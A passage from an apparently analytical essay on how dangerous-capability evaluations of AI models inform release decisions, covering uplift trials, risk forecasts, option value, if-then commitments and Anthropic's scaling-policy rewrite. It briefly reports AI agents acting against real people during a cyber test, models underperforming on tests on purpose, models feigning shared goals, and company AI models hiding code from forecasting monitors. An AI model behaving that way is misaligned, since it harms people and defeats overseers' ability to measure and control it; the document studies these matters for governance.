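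The trial also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months. It acknowledges that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules, and that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

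*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that researchers at Amazon ran on a model before its release. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some used the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it using the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

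The researchers had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the model improved at least one measure by 10% or more of its scale, for both new and revised plans, and both differences were statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the requests it wanted to block and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

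This evaluation changed what the developer did, and its result was specific enough to show which field needed work. But the standard for uplift is demanding. It requires statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, which mainly protects against false alarms. A developer that considers a miss far worse than a false alarm should accept more false alarms. The absence of confirmed uplift in the other three fields is therefore less reassuring than it may seem.

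### Attaching probabilities to harm

To estimate risk from uplift, a developer has to combine it with several quantities that no evaluation measures. Suppose the annual risk is the product of four numbers: how many people attempt an attack, what share of them get past the safeguards, what share of those succeed with the model's help, and how likely a successful attack is to kill many people. If the developer knows each number to within a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the developer knows the risk to within a factor of about 9. A perfect uplift trial would determine one of the four numbers exactly, but the risk would still be uncertain by a factor of about 6.7.

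Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate one part of such a chain. On average, the experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering a weapon, compared with 7% for the biological plans. To judge whether these figures were high, the researchers compared them with the success rate of past attempts. They stress that the estimates are projections, since nobody can ethically carry out the plans.

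Other researchers ask for the final probability directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

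In a follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 47 experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents predicted the results of the laboratory trial and estimated the risk of a major outbreak. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. The table shows how the median estimates in the two surveys changed.

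| New information | Median risk before | Median risk after |
|---|---|---|
| The actual result of the laboratory trial | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A future trial finds that models raise success from 5% to 25% (hypothetical) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A future trial finds that half of novices succeed (hypothetical) | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments (hypothetical when asked) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
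| Safeguards against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza (hypothetical) | 1.25% | 0.4% |

The hypothetical results changed estimates by up to a factor of five, similar to an alarm in the running example. The actual result reduced the median estimate by only a third, and 30 of the 65 respondents didn't change their estimate, although the result had surprised most of them. The median respondent had expected 27% of the participants with models to succeed, but 5% did.

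People may also react less to real evidence than they expect to. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists, a result that the median expert in the first survey associated with a risk of 1.5%. In Parry and colleagues' later survey, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so the comparison is loose.

Respondents disagreed with each other by much more than any of these changes. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. If a developer had five responses with switching points spread evenly between 0.005% and 1%, these respondents would between them recommend all five.

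Estimates also depend heavily on how a survey defines harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower threshold than a deadly epidemic.

### The dispute over unreliable probabilities

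In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability and think all of them fail here.

Nothing like extinction from AI has happened before, so forecasters can't estimate its risk from past cases as a car insurer would. They also lack a trusted model like the one scientists use to estimate the risk from large asteroids, which is based on well-understood physics and observations of thousands of small impacts. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ greatly. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

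Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether to trust their estimates for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict. One reports it exactly, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better on log loss, and about a trillion on the Brier score. Someone who greatly exaggerates small risks could therefore have an excellent record.

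Parry and colleagues' results partly support this. The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. Their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 70. The range of estimates narrowed in the second round, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that published estimates could anchor forecasters, so that they converge without having learned much.

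Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied under the essay that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful in that case too. Another reader objected that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much any particular policy would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking conditional questions about the risk with and without specific safeguards.

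The essay's conclusion is also narrower than its title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities to justify restrictions on the public, because a government owes people an explanation they could reasonably accept. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a developer deciding whether to release a model. They also don't object to forecasts of ordinary AI milestones, where forecasters can build a meaningful track record.

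A developer must choose a response even if it refuses to put a number on the risk, and each response makes sense only over a certain range of risks. The criticism is most damaging to fine distinctions. For example, it would be unreasonable to relax a safeguard because a median forecast had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. A developer can make better use of a rough judgement that the risk is far above or below a level at which the best response changes, or that one safeguard removes most of the risk.

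### Which risks justify more response levels

Evaluation results often change the risk estimate substantially when failures are common enough to count. A developer can run thousands of trials to measure how often its filter blocks legitimate requests or lets through a known kind of attack. It can then adjust the filter in small steps and check the effect of each one.

Cyber capabilities probably justify a few levels. Tests run on computers and have clear outcomes, so developers can repeat them cheaply. Ten attempts per model at AISI's simulated network aren't enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, but a hundred would be. More attempts wouldn't remove the uncertainty about well-defended targets.

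For biological and chemical weapons, the estimates are hardly precise enough to support more than two or three levels of strictness, such as open release, release with strong filters, and access for vetted users only. Trials can detect a very large uplift, but the resulting risk is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Evaluations seem better at showing which subject is dangerous than how dangerous it is. A developer can therefore benefit from using separate filters for separate subjects, as Amazon did, even if each filter can only be on or off.

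Estimates are least precise for the risks from automated AI research and from models that act against their developers' wishes, where evaluators mostly give their conclusions in words. METR described full automation of AI research by Mythos 5.2 as unlikely and gave no probability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Evidence of this kind can justify adding precautions, but it can't show which of several similar sets is right.

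## What evaluations are worth beyond the release decision

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, at the start of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The organisations it advised had no say in whether OpenAI released either model.

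The argument for fine-grained options starts from the premise that an evaluation is useful only if some result would change the response, which so far has meant a developer's choice about one release. But an evaluation that doesn't change this choice may still change what the developer does next, or what other people do.

### Other users of evaluation results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing every model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model has no dangerous capabilities but tries to answer dangerous requests instead of refusing. The developer may still be able to release it safely, because the answers wouldn't help an attacker. But the developer now knows it needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model.

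Governments can use the same pair of results. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses with them, a regulator might allow the developer to offer it through its own servers but not to publish the weights. Financial authorities have an interest too, and *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, discusses how they can respond to AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses by themselves. A bank choosing an AI product could also use the results to decide how much access to give it.

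These users have their own thresholds. In the running example, an alarm raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.1% to only 0.45%, which is too low to change the developer's decision. Suppose network operators could spend 1 unit on early security fixes, which would prevent 400 of the 990 units of loss if the model is dangerous. Their threshold is 1/400, or 0.25%, so they should make the fixes after an alarm but not otherwise. The test is worth about 0.16 units to them and nothing to the developer.

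Some decisions need only a rough answer. The forum post *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* points out that some AI governance choices require knowing only whether human-level AI will arrive before or after about 2030. Its author asks which actions depend on estimates of catastrophic risk, and whether those estimates need to be accurate to a percentage point or only to a factor of ten.

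Defenders also need time to act. Commey's model of AI releases includes a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get an AI model before the public does. The window gives them a head start only if they finish their protections before attackers obtain a similar model and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to obtain one. If defenders need six months on average and the public release comes after six months, they finish before both events 52% of the time. This rises to 74% if they need only three months on average.

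*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also compares early access for defenders with public release, using estimates from a panel of language models. When attackers and defenders both receive each new model, attacks become more frequent as models improve, but defenders end up about as well off as before. Defenders' outcomes depend mainly on the gap between their model and the attackers'.

### Early warning and gaps in testing

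An evaluation can warn people that a capability is approaching a dangerous level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how reliably tests do this. It rests on three assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects.
- Each level has a *test sensitivity rate*, which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests.
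- Evaluators estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

The tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level. Evaluators detect that a system has crossed a threshold when their estimate reaches the threshold. If the sensitivity rate is a constant k and the system is d levels past the threshold, then:

chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−k × d)

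At a rate of 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of detecting a system that is one level past the threshold, and a 92% chance if it is five levels past. If the rate varies by level, k × d becomes the sum of the rates over the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. Tests of levels below the threshold can't reveal that a system has crossed it, however good they are.

In the paper's examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per step of AI progress. The threshold is at level 5, except in the last row of the table. The rate is 2 for strong tests, 0.5 for weak tests, and 0.1 for "almost no tests".

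| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, almost none above | 9% | 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, almost none above | 41% | 1.3 steps |
| Almost none above level 6, threshold also above 6 | Over 80% | About 1 step |

Even weak tests usually detect the crossing if they cover every level. When the tests stop at level 6, evaluators miss five times as many crossings, yet the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.3 because they now miss many of the crossings they would have detected late. A short average delay is therefore poor evidence that an early-warning system works.

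Bova and colleagues also consider the opposite pattern, with almost no tests up to level 6 and good ones above it. Strong tests would then almost certainly detect that the system had crossed the threshold at level 5, about a step later than if they covered every level. But when the system reached the threshold, the evaluators' average estimate would be only about 1. Governments and developers would have seen little sign of the trend and might have prepared nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between the most severe dangers and those just beyond current systems.

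Competition alone can create gaps in testing. If developers invest in tests at first and then cut back to release models faster, their estimates of the danger stay accurate until AI systems exceed what the early tests can measure. The errors then grow suddenly, by which time people may have become confident that they understand the danger.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer sensitivity rates from real evaluations. Real tests can raise false alarms, and AI systems may deliberately underperform on them. The model covers only detection, so it doesn't show whether a warning arrives early enough for anyone to use it.

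### A result that pays off a year later

Suppose a developer has no misuse filter and estimates that its current model has a 0.1% risk. It can test the model for an early form of a dangerous skill. A high score, which has a 25% chance, would raise the estimate to 0.2%, and a low score would reduce it to about 0.07%. The developer should release the model openly in both cases, so the test has no value for this decision.

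The score also predicts the risk from next year's model, which will be 2% if the score is high and 0.2% if it is low. The developer will learn which risk applies before it releases that model, whether or not it runs a test now, but by then it will be too late to build a filter, which takes a year and costs 2 units.

With a filter, next year's developer could choose the guarded release from the running example, which is worth 7 − 100p units when the risk is p. At a 2% risk, the guarded release is worth 5 units, while withholding is worth 0 and an open release loses 10. At a 0.2% risk, an open release is worth 8 and the developer doesn't need the filter. The table shows the payoff next year, minus the cost of any filter.

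| Plan | After a high score (25%) | After a low score (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build the filter | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Always build it | 3 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Test now and build it after a high score | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |

Without a test, the developer should not build the filter, because it would probably be wasted. Testing now therefore raises the average payoff by 0.75 units. If the test missed 41% of the cases that should have scored high, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, the gain would fall to 0.44.

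The value depends on how long the filter takes to build. If the developer could build one in a week, it could wait until it knew how risky next year's model was, and this year's test would be worth nothing. Early warning is most valuable for slow work, such as securing a data centre or training staff to recognise attacks.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions about which people expect to learn more. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the theory with a piece of wild land. Its owner can develop it now or later, but can't restore it afterwards. If the owner will later learn how valuable the wild land is, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because the owner will still be able to use that knowledge. This benefit is the *option value*:

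option value = value of not developing now if the owner will learn more − value of not developing now if the owner won't

Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico, which breeders might use to create a crop that regrows every year. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it, but the option value is still $0.33 billion. The owner should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefit exceeds that of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

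Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that people may later improve a published model beyond what its developer saw in testing. Evaluators therefore have to anticipate such improvements before the weights are published.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold for publishing the weights. Publishing now is worth 5 units on average. If the developer waits a year, it will learn for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the benefit of publishing a safe model will fall from 10 units to 8. Waiting is worth 7.96 units on average, because there is a 99.5% chance that the model will be safe to publish.

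If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth 3.01 units. The option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 4.95 units. The value of information is lower, at 2.96 units, because a developer that expected to learn nothing would publish immediately and get 5. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the option value is never less than the value of information in this kind of all-or-nothing choice.

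The prospect of learning more also lowers the level of risk above which the developer should not publish immediately. If the developer will have perfect information after a year, this threshold falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If it will have only the imperfect test from the running example, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would therefore publish some models too early.

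Waiting has this advantage only if someone learns something from it, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* emphasises. Some harms become visible only when people use a technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. A developer that hosts its own model can reverse its decision. In the earlier staged release example, a trial reveals the danger and the developer can then withdraw the model. At a 0.5% risk, the staged release is worth 8.46 units, more than either publishing or waiting.

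Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, but can't scale back down. The firm takes more risk than society would want, and may know things the regulator doesn't. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well, because the firm has kept its option to stop.

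A speed limit gives the developer intermediate options between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes several tiers of openness for open weights, depending on demonstrated safety. More options can complicate the theory, however. *Information and the concept of option value* states that some of its conclusions need modification when a landowner can develop any share of the land instead of all or none.

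### Why the first premise survives

In all these examples, the evaluation is valuable because it changes what somebody does. The operators install fixes, the developer builds a filter, or the publisher waits. These uses therefore extend the first premise without refuting it, and the theorem that information is worthless unless it affects a choice still holds once the later choices are included.

They do weaken the conclusion that evaluations need fine-grained release options to be useful. The developer in the two-year example had only one sensible response to this year's result, but the test was still worth running. A government or a network operator can also benefit from a result even if the developer can only release or withhold the model.

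In the forum post *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) suggests that capability tests could help people forecast progress, choose which defences to build and know when to sound an alarm. Two commenters doubted that such alarms lead to action. Michael Dickens replied that people with power ignore them, and that companies had released models they thought might have crossed dangerous thresholds. The other expected people to react only to an obvious jump in capability or an incident that affected the public.

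The NCSC's response is a counterexample to the strongest version of this view, since a test led a government agency to issue urgent advice. But the advice reduces harm only if organisations follow it. Anyone who justifies an evaluation as a warning should be able to say who would act on the warning and what they would do.

### When information does harm

A single decision-maker who understands a free test can't be made worse off by seeing the result, because they can always ignore it. But they can be made worse off when other people also respond.

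*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Dropping precautions improves its chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the first row, each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In the second, each team considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, but precautions have twice as much influence on who wins.

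| Race | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, precautions matter more | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information can be dangerous because a leader that learns a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. In the second row of the table, however, public information is safer than private information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that the danger also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When a slight lead is less decisive, public information can make everyone safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

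There is some evidence that competition puts pressure on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and the paper attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a company announcing a breakthrough can push rivals to cut safety evaluations short.

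Published results can also help attackers. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A report that an AI model can take over a company's network might encourage criminals to try, even if it leaves out the method.

Reassuring results do harm when people trust them too much. Suppose a developer believes its test catches 90% of dangerous models, but the true figure is 30%. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 5%, the developer would have withheld the model without a test. When the test finds nothing dangerous, it releases the model, though the risk is still 4.4%, and loses 27 units per model on average. The developer may know about such a weakness while the customers and officials who read its report don't.

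Testing only the safeguarded version of a model can mislead. Bowen and colleagues criticised Google for reporting dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Customers could remove those safeguards by fine-tuning versions of the model, which means training them further on their own data.

The tests can also hurt people. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

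Finally, a developer may avoid a test because of what it would have to do after an alarm. Suppose a law requires developers to withhold any model that fails a dangerous capability test, but lets them decide whether to test. As in an earlier example, the developer receives half the benefits of a release and bears a tenth of the harm. Its model has a 1% risk.

| Policy | Average payoff to the developer | Average payoff to society |
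|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 3.96 | 0 |
| Test, and withhold after an alarm | 3.86 | 6.93 |
| Test, and use a guarded release after an alarm | 4.47 | 7.48 |

The developer would rather not test, although testing would leave it only 0.1 units worse off and society almost 7 units better off. If the law allowed a guarded release after an alarm, the developer would choose to test. Fine-grained options therefore have a benefit that was not included in the calculations for a single decision-maker, because a middle option can determine whether the developer gathers the evidence at all.

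Even if a law made the test compulsory, a developer that expects to lose from an alarm would have a reason to choose a weak test or dismiss the alarm as false. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing and consider it common near deadlines.

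## When coarse rules are better than fine-grained discretion

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. A wide range of possible responses makes this easier, because the developer can often find a slightly lighter one that seems defensible. A rule that fixes a few responses in advance leaves the developer less freedom to choose after seeing the evidence.

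Gaining an option can make other people worse off, even though it can't make the developer worse off by its own standards. Suppose again that the developer receives half the benefits of a release and bears a tenth of the harm. Its model has a 5% risk, and it runs the test from the running example.

| Who decides | After an all-clear | After an alarm | Average payoff to society |
|---|---|---|---|
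| The developer, with two options | Open release | Withhold | 2.65 |
| The developer, with a guarded release as well | Open release | Guarded release | −0.21 |
| A regulator, through a fixed rule | Guarded release | Withhold | 4.86 |

After an alarm, the risk is 19.1%. Even the developer would lose on average from an open release, so it withholds the model when its only options are to release openly or withhold. A guarded release would benefit the developer by about 1 unit on average and leave society about 12 units worse off. Adding the guarded option therefore leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

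The regulator's rule does best, and it uses the guarded release too. The damage in the second row comes from the developer's discretion, and a detailed rule could prevent it just as well as a coarse one. The advantage of coarse rules is that they are easier to write, check and agree on.

### If-then commitments

Under an *if-then commitment*, if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

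His main example involves someone who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon and has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the trigger if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't release or even keep the model. Because tests can't show exactly when a model reaches the trigger, the developer can respond when a model seems close to it.

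People can accept such a commitment even if they disagree about whether or when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect protections soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to give up little more than the cost of testing. The commitment also gives test designers a clear target, and teams that build safeguards can use it to work out what they need to finish and roughly when.

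Outsiders can check a simple rule more easily than a complicated one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce several proposed limits on AI development. To enforce a complete pause, the regulator would have to check that no computers are training or improving models. To enforce a minimum share of computing for safety research, it would have to check how each company classifies its work, and a company could label ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk from each company at about 1% a month. Enforcing that cap would require measuring the risk itself.

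Simple rules may also suit rivals who don't trust each other. The forum post *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty built on if-then commitments, and argues that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would want to verify one another's compliance. A sceptical reader asked how they would verify compliance, and whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The treaty would need a trigger that all sides could recognise in time, which is difficult if a country can hide its most advanced models.

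### Noisy estimates and the middle option

A fixed response can also protect a developer from trusting its estimates too much. Suppose a model's true risk is 1%, but the developer's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. A developer that trusted the estimate would release the model openly at 0.1% and withhold it at 10%. At the true risk, both choices are worth 0, while a rule that always required a guarded release would be worth 6.

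A developer that knew how noisy its estimate was would ignore it and choose the guarded release even without a rule. So the rule helps only a developer that is overconfident or uses the noise as an excuse.

This argument supports ignoring small differences in evidence, but it doesn't support limiting the developer to release or withholding. Suppose the true risk is 0.3% and the developer overestimates it as 1.5%. With only those two options, it would withhold a model worth 7 units. If a guarded release worth 6.7 units were also available, the developer would choose that and lose only 0.3 units by its mistake. A guarded release may therefore be the most useful option when estimates are poor.

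### The dispute over Anthropic's 2024 policy

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, tied some responses directly to test results. For autonomous abilities, for example, the trigger was passing at least half of a set of tasks. In October 2024 the company adopted a more flexible version, in which staff would write a report arguing that a model was far enough below a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the argument was convincing.

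One critic complained that the new policy fixed almost nothing in advance and gave the final decision to an executive with strong commercial reasons to release. The critic also objected to a change in how the policy treats models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. This ability used to trigger stricter safeguards, but under the new policy it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation.

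A defender replied that the first policy hadn't specified its tests in full either. In the defender's reading, the two officials could reject a report that a model was safe, but couldn't overrule staff who had found it dangerous. The critic accepted both corrections but still thought the later policy was weaker, because it replaced a published pass mark with an internal process that outsiders couldn't see. The defender conceded that the later policy let Anthropic keep a model on the market under interim protections, with no plan for what to do if the full protections proved impossible.

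Anthropic justified the flexibility by pointing to its first year, when it finished one set of tests three days late to improve them and replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered more accurate. Following the original text exactly would have produced worse evidence.

The critic's remaining objection is strong, because a published pass mark lets outsiders see when a company has broken a commitment. But a pass mark is useful only while the test measures something dangerous, and by 2026 Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its quick biology and autonomy tests to be informative. A company could keep much of the benefit by publishing its pass marks and letting an outside body approve any change to them.

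### When a costly trigger comes close

By 2026 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite that removed the implied promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains how the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement. People at Anthropic understood the next thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

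Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Anthropic acknowledged a temptation to define the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

The same company had applied its less burdensome ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had shown that the model needed them. The contrast suggests that a developer will more readily admit to crossing a line when the consequences are manageable. Developers may therefore report results more honestly under several moderate steps than under one drastic step, even if the drastic step looks stricter.

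Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its scaling policy, because the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. A commenter doubted that this was much of a success, estimating that people could still jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours of effort.

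The commenter also called the 2026 rewrite a broken promise. Anthropic employees had repeatedly told the commenter that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had. It could keep its promise to pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but rely on an escape clause that allowed weaker protections if competitors had them too, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They think the last choice was best, because a company should be honest about promises it won't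 keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it by pausing would have been a credible warning. The company's new risk reports and safety goals still depend largely on its own account of its progress.

The Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that voluntary commitments would be too weak to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and it called for outside auditors and eventually regulation. Anthropic's experience supports that view. A company that can rewrite its own rule still has discretion, so a coarse rule binds a developer only if someone else can enforce it.

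People may also get used to capabilities that once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks developers to honour the commitments they might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things. Some of those triggers might have been mistaken, since nobody in 2020 knew which early signs would matter, but a developer that dismisses each trigger when it is met will never act on its commitments.

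Even a rule that everyone obeys makes no use of information about differences in risk between its thresholds. If a regulator required developers to withhold every model with a risk above 1%, they would have to withhold a model with a 2% risk as well as one with a 50% risk, even though a guarded release at 2% would be worth 5 units.

### Abaluck's forecasts and a single pause

A rule can combine a finely graded estimate with a coarse response. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI systems forecast the probability of disaster at each leading company, and that a high forecast trigger a pause. Existing if-then commitments take effect only once a model has a dangerous capability. Abaluck worries that the measured capabilities may be a poor guide to danger, or that an unmeasured capability may become dangerous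 first.

The proposal works as follows:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems from different AI models. They can read each company's code, training runs and research notes.
2. Each system separately estimates the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continues its current or planned work.
3. A rule agreed in advance combines the estimates into one headline figure, for example by taking the highest risk.
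4. If the figure is too high, the company must pause the development of frontier models while people carry out a thorough audit.
5. The company may resume when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Each forecast needs a precise definition. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast is the probability that, within about a year of that date, an incident kills at least a million people and access to the model is a substantial cause.

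The forecasting systems would first have to outperform human forecasters on more frequent events, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Abaluck found that the best language models now predict public events about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. Access to company secrets might close the gap. But success with frequent events wouldn't prove that the systems could tell a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 1% chance, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised about human forecasters.

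The forecasting systems would run on secure computers and send out only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies wouldn't know which AI models were assessing them, which should make collusion harder. Hiding information could lead to large fines, loss of permission to train models, or criminal charges. Abaluck accepts that regulators probably can't entirely stop a company's AI models from hiding code from the forecasting systems.

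A monthly cap on risk can sound much stricter than it is. Abaluck says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the threshold for a pause open. Although 10% is a very high limit, a company that stayed exactly at the AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month would slightly exceed it, with a risk of about 11% over the year.

Most changes in the forecast wouldn't change the regulator's response. If the threshold were 5%, a rise from 1% to 4% would have no immediate effect, and the regulator would treat 6% and 60% alike. A company could still notice a rise below the threshold and fix the cause before it had to pause.

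A single response also doesn't depend on what is causing the risk. Suppose two companies each have a forecast of 5%. At one, attackers are misusing a model, and a better filter would remove most of the danger. At the other, staff can't control a model and need time to find out why, so a filter wouldn't help. The rule would pause both companies, although the first needs a filter more than a pause.

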